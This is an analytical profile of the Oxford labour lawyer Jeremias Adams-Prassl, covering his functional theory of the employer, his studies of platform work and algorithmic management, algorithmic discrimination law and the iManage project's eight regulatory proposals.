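# Jeremias Adams-Prassl: his career, research on algorithmic management and policy work

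## Legal training and the question of who is an employer, to 2015

Jeremias Adams-Prassl is Professor of Law at the University of Oxford and a Fellow of Magdalen College. He studies what employment law should do when software hires, supervises and dismisses people, which lawyers call algorithmic management. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, a law on people who work through apps, includes parts of his team's proposals. Oxford Law Faculty's *The algorithmic boss* describes the relationship between complexity and responsibility as a "golden thread" in his research, going back to his doctoral work on how corporations use legal structures to obscure control.

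He read law at Oxford and Paris II and took an LL.M. at Harvard Law School. Mark Freedland, a leading British labour lawyer, supervised his 2012 Oxford doctorate, and the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council funded it. According to Magdalen College's *Professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl*, he was a Stipendiary Lecturer at Jesus College and a Fellow of St John's College before he rejoined Magdalen as a Law Fellow in 2014. He was an associate professor when *The Concept of the Employer*, the book that grew out of his doctorate, appeared in 2015. He has since become Professor of Law, Deputy Director of Oxford's Institute of European and Comparative Law and Dean of Degrees at Magdalen. Oxford Law Faculty's *Jeremias Adams-Prassl* also lists a shared post as Associate Dean for Research and an honorary doctorate from Lund. He published as Jeremias Prassl until about 2019.

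### Why legal status matters

British law divides working people into three groups with different levels of protection. Employees work under a contract of employment. "Worker" is a wider category that includes people who personally do work for someone other than a client or customer. The rest are self-employed. According to the reference article *Employment contract in English law*, workers get the minimum wage, holidays, the right to join a union and protection against discrimination. Employees also get notice, rights on dismissal and redundancy, maternity leave, and some security if the business fails or changes hands.

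The self-employed get very little of this. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, points to shop assistants whom a London clothes store takes on as freelancers, with no legal right to the minimum wage or paid sick leave. Self-employed people may not even be free to agree a minimum fee among themselves, because competition law can forbid it, as Prassl and Risak, in *Uber, TaskRabbit, & Co*, point out. (Martin Risak is a labour lawyer at the University of Vienna; their article takes the ideas below to online platforms.)

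A claimant who qualifies for a right, such as notice or the minimum wage, must also identify who owes it. English law makes the questions of who is an employee and who is an employer circular, because a contract of employment exists only if one party has the features of an employee and the other has those of an employer. Courts have spent decades on the first question and very little time on the second.

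Merana James worked for Greenwich council in London through an agency from 2001, and kept the same job when she changed agencies two years later. She had a written "Temporary worker agreement" with the agency but no express contract with the council. According to *Who employs the agency worker*, by the law firm Willans, she went on sick leave in 2004 and returned to find that the agency had sent a replacement and the council no longer required her. The Court of Appeal decided in 2008 that she was not the council's employee. Her contract with the agency and the agency's contract with the council explained everything that had happened, so the judges saw no need to imply a contract between James and the council. New Law Journal's *Employment Law* (2008) summarised the rule for later cases as applying the ordinary principles on implied contracts and, in very extreme cases, exposing a sham.

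### The argument of *The Concept of the Employer*

Prassl (2015), in *The Concept of the Employer*, traced outcomes like this one to a contradiction in the law's idea of an employer. Lawyers look for a single employer, the other party to the contract, but they decide whether that contract exists by looking at functions that several organisations can share.

Lawyers have long looked for a single employer. Prassl's short summary of the book, *Reconsidering the Notion of Employer in the Era of the Fissured Workplace*, starts with the master in the old law of master and servant, a single person who gave the orders. Contract then became the main way lawyers described work, and because a contract of employment has two sides, they expected to find one party on each. Company law reinforced this expectation. Since *Salomon* in 1897, the courts have treated a company as a legal person separate from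 its owners, and they accept that a corporate group may arrange its companies to contain liability. An employee of one company in the group generally cannot hold the others liable, even where managers run the whole group as one business.

The other strand comes from the case law on employees. Judges ask how much control the hirer has, who bears the economic risk, and whether the parties owe each other future work and pay (lawyers call this mutuality of obligation). Prassl read these tests backwards. If control over how someone works makes that person an employee, then exercising that control is part of what makes someone an employer. He arrived at five groups of tasks, the employer functions:

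1. **Inception and termination of the contract of employment:** choosing who works, and dismissing them.
2. **Receiving labour and its fruits:** being the one to whom the worker owes the work and its results.
3. **Providing work and pay.**
4. **Managing the enterprise-internal market:** coordinating everything that goes into production, including what workers do and how they do it.
5. **Managing the enterprise-external market:** doing business for a possible profit, and bearing any loss.

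Existing law identifies an employer by the whole set of functions rather than any one of them, and the details within each function can vary as long as they serve the same purpose. Freedland had drawn up a similar list in 2003. Prassl used such a list to show where the two strands, contract and function, conflict. When one company performs all five functions, both strands identify the same employer. When two organisations share them, the functions suggest two employers, but the contract allows only one or, as in James's case, none.

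Some of the evidence for that sharing comes from his own interviews. Little research existed on how private equity funds deal with the companies they buy, so in early 2010 he interviewed people in and around London funds. Many funds kept lists of executives to place in their companies, and even minor dismissals usually came up in informal phone calls between the fund and the company's chief executive or head of human resources. Some investors asked only to attend board meetings, and the minutes then showed the company's own directors making every decision. His summary cites five interviews, enough to show that a fund can run a workforce from a distance but hardly enough to say how often funds do it.

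Identifying the wrong employer can be as much of a problem as identifying none. EU law requires an employer to consult staff representatives before large-scale redundancies. In December 1999 the board of a Dutch holding company in the Fujitsu Siemens group backed a plan to pull out of a plant at Kilo in Finland. Local managers began consulting six days later, and in February they started to dismiss 350 people. The unions objected that the parent company's board had made the real decision before the consultation began. In 2009 the European Court of Justice held that the duty to consult binds only the company that has an employment relationship with the workers, not the parent that controls it. Prassl objects that consultation does most good before a decision is made, but the ruling places the duty on a company that may not be making the decision.

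His remedy is to let the functions pick out the employer, where the law has relied on the contract. The working definition is a single sentence, which Prassl and Risak repeat word for word. An employer is:

- "the entity, or combination of entities, playing a decisive role": there can be more than one, and a right to decide counts as much as actually deciding;
- "in the exercise of relational employing functions,": the five above;
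- "and regulated or controlled as such in each particular domain of employment law": the answer may differ between, say, wages and safety.

He had tried other wordings. In a talk on his doctoral research, summarised in Oxford Law Faculty's *The Legal Notion of the Employer*, he defined the employer as whoever was "best placed to fulfil the functions". By the time of his thesis, *The notion of the employer in multilateral organisational settings* (Prassl, 2012), he was asking who exercises those functions. This seems an improvement, because a judge can answer that question from evidence about who hired, paid or gave orders, without deciding who ought to carry a duty.

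To apply the definition, a court would first identify everyone who plays a decisive role in managing the work. Being in that group would not by itself create any duties. The court would then ask which function the disputed right regulates and put the duty on whoever exercises that function. A written contract would remain useful evidence, particularly about pay, but would no longer be conclusive.

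### An agency worker under both views

Agency work is the clearest test of all this. An industry count from 2014 put the number of agency workers in Britain at 1.13 million. Clients mostly say they want flexibility, but Prassl also cites an official inquiry into meat and poultry processing, which found that up to a quarter of client firms used agency labour specifically to avoid employment law obligations.

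An agency may hire a warehouse worker and pay her wages, while a client firm tells her what to do each day and can send her away. On the usual reading, her contract with the agency is a contract for services, so she is not its employee, and she has no contract with the client.

| Duty | Received view | Functional view |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Neither firm as her employer, but a special rule in the National Minimum Wage Act 1998 binds whichever is responsible for paying her | The agency, which pays her, and perhaps the client if it fixes the rate |
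| Safe working conditions | The client, under a duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 towards people it does not employ | The client, which directs the work |
| Unfair dismissal | Neither firm | The client, if its word ends the job, and perhaps the agency if it also drops her from its books |

On pay and safety the two views lead to nearly the same result, which helps Prassl's case more than it hurts it. Parliament had already assigned duties according to who pays and who runs the site, and nobody thinks those statutes are unworkable. The courts had done something similar in *Viasystems*, a 2005 case in which a fitter's mate flooded a factory while someone from another subcontractor was supervising him. The Court of Appeal found that both subcontractors had controlled him and made each liable for half the damage.

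The two views lead to different results when a worker is dismissed. Under the received view, she can lose her job overnight and have no one to claim against, although somebody clearly chose to end it. Under the functional view she has a defendant, but identifying the right one takes some work, because agencies usually carry out the removal, clients usually ask for it, and some clients keep a direct right to dismiss. Responsibility for hiring can be just as mixed. The agency normally selects the workers, but some clients have reportedly specified the race or nationality of the people they wanted, and it would be odd to treat the agency as the only one choosing in such a case.

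### Reception, and the problem of certainty

Oxford's law faculty and Magdalen launched the book in November 2015 with a panel of the labour lawyer Hugh Collins and specialists in tax and private law (Oxford Law Faculty, *The Concept of the Employer*, 2015). Cabrelli (2016), in *Jeremias Prassl, The Concept of the Employer*, considered it the first comprehensive critique of the single-employer idea in the English-speaking common law world, and long overdue. He also placed it in a line of earlier papers by Collins, Freedland, Judy Fudge and others. That seems fair, since Freedland and Paul Davies had suggested in 2006 that the trouble lay "in the unitary analysis of the employer". Prassl added the full diagnosis and a definition to go with it. Fudge called his contribution "pathbreaking" in the *Industrial Law Journal*, and the publisher quotes her on its own page.

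McGaughey (2016), in *Social Rights and the Function of Employing Entities*, praised the functional concept of the employer as an "elegant model". In *Autoclenz v Belcher*, a 2011 case about car valets whose contracts described them as self-employed, the Supreme Court had told judges to look at the real relationship rather than just the paperwork. McGaughey argued that the functional concept logically complements that approach, because if courts look at the real relationship to decide who is an employee, they can do the same to decide who owes the employer's duties.

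The definition may not be certain enough for courts, because "decisive" is a question of degree. A client that tells an agency to send someone else tomorrow has surely played a decisive role, but a fund that rings a chief executive to discuss redundancies may or may not have. The claimant would also have to prove that role, and Prassl's own interviews suggest that the evidence will sometimes be a telephone call or a conversation over lunch. The general definition has no fallback for doubtful cases. Under the minimum wage rule for agency workers, by contrast, if neither firm is responsible for paying the worker, the one that actually pays owes the wage.

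Prassl first answers that the existing law is "unclear, incoherent, and open to easy manipulation" once more than one organisation is involved. A rule that consistently leaves agency workers without an employer is predictable, but only the firms benefit. His definition also limits the effect of a borderline decision, since a firm that counts as the employer for pay does not automatically become the employer for everything else. He sees "relatively little, if any, need for radical innovation", because British statutes and judgments already contain most of the techniques. The book also draws on German law, which has a developed body of rules for employment within corporate groups.

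This is convincing for wages and safety, where Parliament itself had named the function, but his own examples from other areas count against him. The Court of Appeal declined to find an employer for Merana James. The Court of Justice confined the duty to consult to the contractual employer, despite a preamble under which the duty should apply even when a controlling company makes the decision. In strike law, workers may lawfully act only against their immediate employer, and British judges have read that narrowly too. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged in 2014 that employers could exploit such a rule by splitting themselves into separate companies, but it still upheld the British ban on secondary action. Judges could perhaps have developed a functional definition of the employer from the materials Prassl collected, but the higher courts had mostly chosen not to, and he probably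 needed legislation for dismissal, consultation and strikes.

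## From platform work to the automated manager, 2015 to 2020

Prassl had already studied agency work, which involves a three-way relationship between worker, agency and client. Platforms such as Uber created the same relationship with an app in place of the agency. A customer orders a ride or a cleaner by phone, the platform finds someone to do the job, and its terms describe that person as an independent contractor. Uber told British passengers that it only took bookings as the driver's agent, and in its American terms it stated in capital letters that it did not provide transport.

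Prassl and Risak took this up in 2016, when courts were already struggling with platforms. They quoted an American judge who, in a case against Lyft, a rival of Uber, compared deciding a driver's status to being "handed a square peg and asked to choose between two round holes". Testing each contract separately can leave a driver, like an agency worker, with no employer. The contract with the passenger lasts for a single ride, which is too short to look like employment, and a driver who can turn down any ride seems to have no obligation to the platform. Prassl and Risak likened this to judging a cloth by its threads and ignoring the knitting pattern. They instead asked who performs the five employer functions and used the answer to determine the worker's status.

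### Uber and TaskRabbit

They tried this on Uber and on TaskRabbit, a service for hiring help with cleaning, shopping or repairs. Their evidence came from the companies' own terms, press reports and drivers' blogs, so it describes the two platforms as they worked around 2015.

| Employer function | Uber | TaskRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Inception and termination | Uber checks licences, insurance and cars, and can deactivate a driver | The platform vets workers and can remove them, but a low rating brings probation or poorer tasks instead |
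| Receiving labour and its fruits | Uber takes the fare and handles complaints | Usually the platform, which invoices the client; on longer business jobs, the client too |
| Providing work and pay | Uber supplies the passengers, keeps 20 to 30 per cent of the fare and passes on the rest | The platform pays, but clients can choose a worker and many workers set their own rate |
| Managing the enterprise-internal market | Uber directs the route, restricts the type of car and supervises through ratings | The platform bans some tasks and forbids substitutes; client and worker settle how to do the job |
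| Managing the enterprise-external market | Uber sets fares by algorithm and owns the brand | Depends on who sets the price, brings the tools and finds the clients |

Uber's drivers log on when they like, which seems to count against the first function, but in practice they had to accept about 80 per cent of requests, usually without knowing the destination. Drivers whose average rating fell below 4.6 out of 5 could lose access to the app, and they usually had to take an Uber-approved retraining course to get it back.

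The fifth function is harder to attribute to Uber, because a driver who works more earns more, as a small business would. Prassl and Risak responded by citing US Department of Labor guidance, under which the test is whether a worker's managerial skill can affect profit and loss. Working longer hours is not managerial skill, and an hourly employee can do it too. This is probably the weakest of their five answers on Uber, since they hardly consider the cost to drivers of supplying their own cars, though drivers who cannot set the fare have few business decisions left to make.

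Price is also the main reason Prassl and Risak treated TaskRabbit differently from Uber. TaskRabbit's workers originally bid for jobs in auctions. In 2014 the platform switched to an algorithm that offers the client a selection of workers, each with an hourly rate. Some workers became skilled at pricing and earned more than $1,000 a week, while others barely made the minimum wage. Prassl and Risak concluded that Uber is the sole employer of its drivers and owes them every employment right, whereas TaskRabbit, its clients and sometimes the workers share the employer's role.

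Two hypothetical workers show how that division would operate. A cleaner who is new to a platform accepts the price it sets, but the flat is too big to clean in the time allowed, so his hourly pay drops below the minimum wage. The platform owes him the difference because it fixed the rate. If the client insists on harsh chemicals, the client is responsible for his safety. An IT specialist sets her own high rate, so nobody has to top up her pay when a job overruns. But if the platform's ratings are systematically biased against women, she can hold the platform liable for discrimination. A single label of "employee" or "contractor" could not treat her as self-employed for wages and still protect her against discrimination.

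The drawback of this precision is that a court has to find out how a platform worked at the time of each dispute. TaskRabbit had already changed its pay system several times, and a company that wanted to avoid a particular duty could presumably do the same.

### *Humans as a Service*

In 2018 Prassl turned the argument into a book for general readers, *Humans as a Service*. The title adapts Jeff Bezos's phrase "people as a service". Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, used it in 2006 to describe the company's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Prassl argued that platforms present themselves as marketplaces but often behave like traditional employers. He later told Oxford Law Faculty that there was "nothing novel" about the legal side, because some employers had long disguised their staff as self-employed. He thought the new part was how tightly apps could control those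 people.

He thought politicians had confused the two. When the British retailer Sports Direct was criticised for its zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no minimum hours, Parliament humiliated its founder, Mike Ashley, and Prassl thought it was right to do so. The sharing economy, meanwhile, had its own cross-party caucus in the US Congress.

Ratings are the best example of this new form of control. Customers learn very little from them because almost all workers score near the top. In *What if your boss was an algorithm?* (2019), Prassl followed the writer Tom Slee in treating ratings as a substitute for managers. Internal Uber documents suggested that fewer than 3 per cent of drivers were at risk of deactivation over low ratings in 2014. The threat of deactivation may have controlled drivers without being used often, but the low figure could also mean that few drivers worried about it.

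Uber gently steers drivers through pricing, raising fares where demand is high. The researchers Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark found that drivers trying to log off might get a message about high demand nearby and the money they could make by staying. Uber could also lock drivers out of the app for up to ten minutes if they kept refusing unprofitable rides. No manager gives an order in any of these cases, but Prassl wanted the legal idea of control to cover them.

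His main remedy was to apply existing law. He claimed that most gig work falls within employment law, and he rejected the all-or-nothing choice between employee and entrepreneur. He wanted courts to look at the whole relationship between customer, worker and platform, case by case. Some American economists and lawyers wanted a new status of "independent worker", but he and Risak had already doubted that platform work was distinct enough to need its own category. He argued that once platforms bore the full cost of employing people, they would compete on equal terms with firms that already did. He expected consumers, taxpayers and even the platforms to benefit, and left part of the regulation to consumer and tax law.

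In *A Book Review*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, Václav Janeček, then a doctoral student in law at Oxford, found Prassl's case against all-or-nothing classification convincing but some of the evidence thin. Prassl wrote that only a little over half of registered Uber drivers were still active after a year, and took this as a sign of how disheartening the work could be. The figure covers only American drivers who made their first trip in the first half of 2013. Janeček also thought that evidence of low pay and long hours for some workers did not prove that such conditions were becoming the norm. These criticisms are fair, but they weaken the book's picture of the gig economy more than its legal argument, which depends on how platforms operate.

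He was also unsure who would owe the duties, since Prassl wants platforms to bear them but admits that platforms do not always perform every function. The 2016 article deals with this better than the book seems to, because its example of the cleaner shows how to split the duties.

Both Janeček and Andrei Rogobete, of the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, complained that Prassl had neglected the alternatives to employment law. Rogobete, in *"Humans as a Service" by Jeremias Prassl*, wanted more on market corrections, independent reviews and the damage a bad reputation can do to a company. Janeček wanted a comparison with other kinds of regulation and was surprised that the book did not discuss competition law. Prassl argues in the book that employment law is "much the most efficient way" to make employers carry the costs of their business, but that claim needs a comparison with the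 alternatives to support it.

Prassl has a better answer to Rogobete in his earlier work with Risak. Bad employers lose out in a market when workers can leave, but platform workers can't take their ratings with them. Because the best-paid tasks go to people with high ratings, workers who switch platforms have to start again at the bottom. This suggests that reputation alone would be slow to solve the problem, though it doesn't rule out a solution without regulation.

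### Insecure work and access to justice

Over the same years he worked with the Oxford economist Abi Adams-Prassl, who published as Abi Adams until about 2019. They wrote about zero-hours contracts with Mark Freedland in 2015. The International Labour Organization later commissioned them to report on how common such contracts were in Britain, what conditions workers faced and whether they could enforce their rights.

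Adams and Prassl were reading employment tribunal decisions to see how the legal tests of employment status worked in practice when they noticed that the number of cases had fallen sharply, according to the University of Oxford's *Abolishing Employment Tribunal Fees*. Since July 2013, claimants had been paying up to £1,200 to bring a case. Adams and Prassl reported in *Vexatious Claims* (2017) that claims dropped by nearly 80 per cent within a year.

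Abi Adams-Prassl modelled a rational claimant, who sues only if the likely award exceeds the cost of getting it. Survey data on tribunal applicants showed that most awards were small. After fees, the majority of successful claimants would have lost money by suing, so a sensible worker would drop even a strong claim if it was small enough. English judges had concentrated on whether people could afford the fees, but Jeremias argued that European case law treated ability to pay as only one factor among several. The article won the *Modern Law Review*'s prize for the best paper of 2017, and in 2020 they extended it into a general framework for judging when a system of justice is unfair as a whole.

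This matters for platform work because the sums in dispute are often small. A cleaner with a good claim to a few hours' wages gains little from a better definition of the employer if pursuing the claim costs more than the wages.

### The algorithmic boss

Economics also shaped Prassl's 2019 article on algorithmic management, for which he credited discussions with Adams-Prassl. Most debate at the time was about robots taking jobs. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that just under half of US employment was at high risk of automation, with low-paid work the most exposed and managers fairly safe. Prassl instead expected software to change managers' jobs first.

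He reasoned in part that low-paid work is harder to automate than it looks. He drew on the economist David Autor's argument that many ordinary tasks depend on judgement and common sense that people cannot write down as rules. One of Prassl's own examples is cleaning behind a corner full of cables. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had already objected that machines can learn what humans cannot teach them. Prassl's evidence that snow and plastic bags confuse self-driving cars is also now dated. He accepted that no sector would stay beyond the reach of automation in the long run. He also conceded the American labour lawyer Cynthia Estlund's point that making workers more expensive to employ gives firms a reason to automate whatever jobs they can, which complicates the case for his remedies.

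The stronger part of the argument is about information. Employers don't know how good an applicant will be, and monitoring the people they hire costs money. Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", an early attempt to measure and direct every task, failed partly because watching each worker cost too much. Software makes watching one more worker almost free. A firm could therefore automate much of the supervision of cleaners or drivers long before it could automate their work.

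Platforms were the laboratory for this, and by 2019 Prassl could point to tools for every stage of an ordinary job:

- **Hiring:** A company called Fama screened applicants' online presence for employers. Amazon reportedly abandoned a recruitment tool after it began to reject women for engineering roles.
- **Supervision:** Humanyze, which grew out of research at MIT, sold a badge that recorded whether staff were moving or talking, and how close they were to colleagues. It did not record what they said.
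- **Dismissal:** Amazon's warehouse system tracked each worker's productivity and issued warnings by itself. Two final written warnings, or six warnings of any kind within a year, produced a termination notice.

Adams-Prassl's cases are well chosen, but he did not count how many firms used such tools or how many managers they replaced. In 2019, the claim that management would be automated first was a reasoned forecast rather than a measured trend. He did not treat the tools as simply harmful. He quoted an account of Bank of America, which found from wearable-device data that staff worked better when they took breaks together. After the bank let everyone do so, performance rose by 23 per cent and stress in workers' voices fell by 19 per cent. The writer he quoted also warned that people may neglect whatever part of the job the software fails to measure.

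Prassl's main worry was that the same tools increase an employer's control and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Judges have legal doctrines for looking behind a sham contract or a subsidiary, but with machine learning the technology itself is opaque. The system finds patterns in large amounts of data and keeps changing the weight it gives each factor, so it may be impossible to reconstruct the reason for a dismissal even a few days later. It is also unclear whether to blame the employer, the software's designers or whoever supplied faulty data.

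The Amazon case shows both effects. Details of Amazon's dismissal system came out because a worker alleged that the company had dismissed him in retaliation for trade union activity. Amazon replied that a neutral algorithm had found him unproductive, and that local managers had no input into the system and did not understand its details. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and it used the managers' ignorance as a reason to clear them.

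But Amazon was clearly the employer in that case. It hired the worker, paid him and chose to use the software, so the functional concept would identify it immediately. The software hid the reason for the dismissal. Prassl somewhat conflated the problem of identifying the employer with the problem of finding out why it made a decision, and the two probably need different solutions. Rules on who counts as an employer can deal with the first, while the second calls for rules on records, explanations and proof.

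Prassl doubted that discrimination law, which is built around causes, could cope with decisions based on correlations. A program might predict from someone's taste for sugary drinks that she will become disabled in old age, and recommend dismissing her now, but that taste is not a protected characteristic. He had more hope that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would limit what data employers collect. He was less confident that it would force them to explain their decisions, because scholars disagreed about whether it contains a right to an explanation.

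The pandemic soon took monitoring beyond the workplace. In *When Your Boss Comes Home*, Adams-Prassl (2020) wrote that Covid-19 had brought the future of work much faster than anyone could have imagined, as people across the world had to work from home. In 2017, European data protection authorities had considered software for watching home workers and thought an employer was very unlikely to have a lawful reason for recording someone's keystrokes and mouse movements.

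## The iManage project and its proposals, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 Adams-Prassl had identified problems with algorithmic management but had no detailed set of rules to address them. In September that year the European Research Council awarded him €1.5 million for a five-year project to develop such rules. An algorithm had just set British pupils' A-level grades. The Oxford Faculty of Law, in *Jeremias Adams-Prassl awarded €1.5m by the ERC for research into AI*, called the result a "fiasco" and warned that recruitment software could make similar mistakes by looking for candidates who resemble existing staff. Adams-Prassl stressed that people choose how to use technology and that there is "nothing inherent in tech development".

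According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *iMANAGE*, the project ran from April 2021 to March 2026. Of its four strands, one identified the problems and designed remedies, two dealt with discrimination and data protection, and the last took the results to governments, employers' organisations and unions.

Halefom Abraha specialised in data protection. The GDPR lets EU countries write more specific rules for employment, and the project's official report, CORDIS's *Rethinking Employment Law for a world of Algorithmic Management*, credits him with the first comprehensive study of how they had done so. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth worked on discrimination and impact assessments and later became a barrister. Michael "Six" Silberman had been a software engineer and then an official of the German union IG Metall. Sangh Rakshita worked on technology regulation and has since moved to Tilburg to study algorithmic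 discrimination by public authorities.

The team's definition of algorithmic management has two parts, joined by "and/or":

- collecting or creating any information, whether or not it identifies anyone, in order to organise, monitor, supervise or evaluate work;
- using that information to "support, augment, or fully automate" decisions about working conditions, from access to work and pay to discipline and dismissal.

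The definition is very broad. It covers a keystroke logger whose data nobody has used yet and a score that a manager only glances at. Read literally, its first part would also cover a supervisor's handwritten notes, so the limit has to come from the word "algorithmic" because the definition doesn't state one.

### When biased software discriminates directly

In 2019 Adams-Prassl doubted that discrimination law could cope with decisions based on correlations, but by 2022 he was more optimistic. EU and British law distinguish direct discrimination, where someone is treated less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. Most scholars put biased software in the indirect category, since few programs use sex as an input and few employers mean any harm.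 *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker and colleagues, 2020), for example, associated direct discrimination with intentional practices such as hiding bias in the data. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued that this consensus was wrong in law and undesirable in practice. Neither EU nor British law requires intent for direct discrimination, so some biased algorithms could fall under it.

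Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on the CVs of people it has hired before, most of them men. The employer doesn't give the model the applicants' sex, but the model still learns to take points off a CV that names a women's college, and an applicant who went to one misses an interview by a few points. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool similarly marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

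If the applicant claims indirect discrimination, she has to show that the tool puts women at a disadvantage. The employer can then reply that the tool is a suitable and necessary way to find good staff, and may point out that people with high scores are later promoted. Kelly-Lyth (2023) explains the flaw in this defence in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*. If the managers who decide on promotions favour men, the model is accurately predicting their bias. A court might still accept the defence.

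A claim of direct discrimination takes a different course. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, a follow-up that Binns and Adams-Prassl co-wrote, set out two things she would need to show:

1. **Proxy capacity:** the college has an "inextricable link" to sex. Only women attended it, so everyone who loses those points is a woman. It doesn't matter that most women went elsewhere. In *James v Eastleigh*, a British case, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule discriminated directly against men, although it affected only those aged 60 to 64.
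2. **Proxy use:** the model actually relied on the college, and this had a significant influence on her score. A model that could work out her sex but gave the information no weight would not be discriminating in this way.

If she shows both, the employer generally has no chance to justify itself. The exceptions are narrow, mainly for jobs that genuinely require a particular characteristic and for some differences of treatment by age. Accuracy is not a defence, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against insurers setting premiums by sex even though sex helps to predict claims. The employer also could not easily blame the company that sold it the software. Kelly-Lyth compares the model to a paper form that deducts five points for attending a girls' school, where the employer is liable whatever the person filling in the form was thinking.

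The example becomes harder if the college later started admitting men. Its name alone would no longer identify women, but its name combined with an applicant's age might. Weerts and colleagues call this a complex proxy, and they don't know how many such combinations the courts will accept. Statistical checks can also miss a simple proxy. Using a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, Weerts and colleagues measured how much a person's relationship to the householder reveals about their sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was only 0.271, even though almost everyone listed as "husband" was male and almost everyone listed as "wife" was female.

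Courts disagree on how close the link has to be. British judges require an "exact correspondence", so that only members of the protected group lose out. The Court of Justice has been more flexible, holding that a workplace ban on large religious or political signs could be direct religious discrimination even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. It is still unclear whether an overlap of 80 or 90 per cent would be enough.

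Scholars also disagree more fundamentally about what direct discrimination is. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that the decision-maker must regard the protected characteristic as a reason for the treatment. They were not writing about algorithms, but it is hard to see how that test could be met when a model has no information about sex and the employer using it has never looked inside it.

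A human recruiter discriminates directly if sex influences a decision, even subconsciously. In the 2022 article, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth also argued, more ambitiously, that a model that learns this bias from past decisions should count as discriminating directly too. Such a model might reward slow speech, active verbs and certain sports because earlier recruiters preferred men. None of those traits belongs only to men, so the test for proxies would not catch the bias. The follow-up article left this kind of discrimination aside because judges had decided the human cases by intuition, without producing a test that anyone could apply to a machine.

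The argument about the women's college is convincing, at least where the link to sex is exact. But this kind of bias is probably also the easiest for an employer to remove, by deleting college names from the data. The model may then rely on information less closely linked to sex, and the applicant would again have to argue about justification unless the courts accept the more ambitious claim.

### The Blueprint

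The team gave discrimination law as an example of an old rule that could adapt. *Regulating algorithmic management* (Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues, 2023), known as the Blueprint, identified two problems that existing law could not handle. First, employers collect so much data that they harm workers' privacy and know far more than the workers they bargain with. Second, people lose control over decisions, and this includes the managers who are supposed to make them, because most firms buy their management software from outside and may not understand it.

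The team matched four proposals to each gap:

| Gap | Proposal | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and unequal information | 1. Prohibitions | No monitoring outside work, in private spaces or of private conversations; no use of data to manipulate workers or predict whether they will exercise their rights |
| | 2. Limited legal grounds | Systems must be necessary for the employment contract, a legal duty or someone's vital interests, and must work proportionately |
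| | 3. Notice to individuals | Employers explain their systems to applicants and workers, at least once a year during employment |
| | 4. Information for representatives | Access to system information and, with workers' consent, individual data; a right to bring collective claims |
| Loss of human agency | 5. No automated dismissal | A person must be meaningfully involved in ending employment |
| | 6. Human review | Workers can get reasons, contest a decision and have errors corrected |
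| | 7. Consultation | Employers consult representatives on the design, purchase and use of systems |
| | 8. Impact assessments | Employers assess the effects on working conditions every year and publish the results |

The prohibitions depend on what an employer does with data, because data protection law covers only information about identifiable people. The American grocery chain Whole Foods gave its stores a "risk score" for how likely their staff were to unionise. If a company calculated such a score using only anonymous, aggregated data and closed a store because of it, the GDPR would not apply.

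The second proposal is much stricter than it first appears, because it would allow mostly software that is "strictly necessary" for the employment contract. The team ruled out workers' consent as a legal ground, because few employees can refuse their employer, and "legitimate interests", because almost any system serves some business interest. In June 2026 Adams-Prassl reissued the eight proposals in a policy brief, *Regulating AI at Work*. In it he praised a system at BT, the telecoms company, that matches repair jobs to engineers. Workers helped to design it, and it cut costs while leaving them a say in their schedules. But BT might struggle to show that its engineers' contracts strictly require the system. Unless courts read "necessary" generously, the rule would forbid some of the systems the team wants to encourage.

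The proposals on agency place people at four points around an automated decision, which the team calls the loop. Humans *before* the loop are worker representatives whom an employer consults about which productivity-tracking features to switch on in office software such as Microsoft Teams. If scores from those features count towards a dismissal, a human *in* the loop must take part in the decision before it takes effect. A worker who gets a formal warning because of a low score can turn to a human *after* the loop, who explains the score, hears her side and corrects the score if the data was wrong. Humans *above* the loop review the whole system once a year and may notice patterns that no individual case would reveal.

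The team wanted a human in the loop only for dismissal. Dismissal is unusually harmful, and the law already has to determine when it happens, so it is clear when the person should step in. Requiring human review of more kinds of decision would also give reviewers too many cases to do more than approve them. The team cited an industry survey in which 88 per cent of 1,250 American employers had dismissed workers after installing monitoring software. This suggests that consultation should come early, although the survey figure does not show how many of those dismissals the software caused.

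### Consultation or agreement

Under the seventh proposal, an employer must inform and listen to worker representatives but can then go ahead anyway. Co-determination, which is well established in Germany, gives representatives a share in the decision, so the employer needs their agreement on some subjects. The labour lawyers Zoe Adams and Johanna Wenckebach argued for it in the same 2023 journal issue as the Blueprint. They thought the power relations in algorithmically managed workplaces made co-determination especially necessary, and they suggested ways to introduce it across the EU.

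Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano, who also wrote the book *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*, made a similar point in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (30 November 2026). Writing about the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act rather than the Blueprint, they argued that workers gain no real influence from hearing about a system shortly before an employer installs it, and that collective bargaining should cover both its design and its introduction. The evidence they cite supports consultation more than their argument does. In an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs. But German firms often have strong worker representation, so consultation may have more influence there than elsewhere.

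The 2026 brief keeps the Blueprint's position that consultation is "a minimum requirement" and that countries that already have co-determination should explicitly extend it to algorithmic management. German workers would therefore get a stronger right than British ones. This makes the proposal easier to fit into different national systems, but it gives the least to workers whose representatives are already weak. The critics seem to be right on this point, because the Blueprint describes the loss of agency as a problem of power, and consultation does not change who makes the decisions.

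### The case against a general right to a human decision

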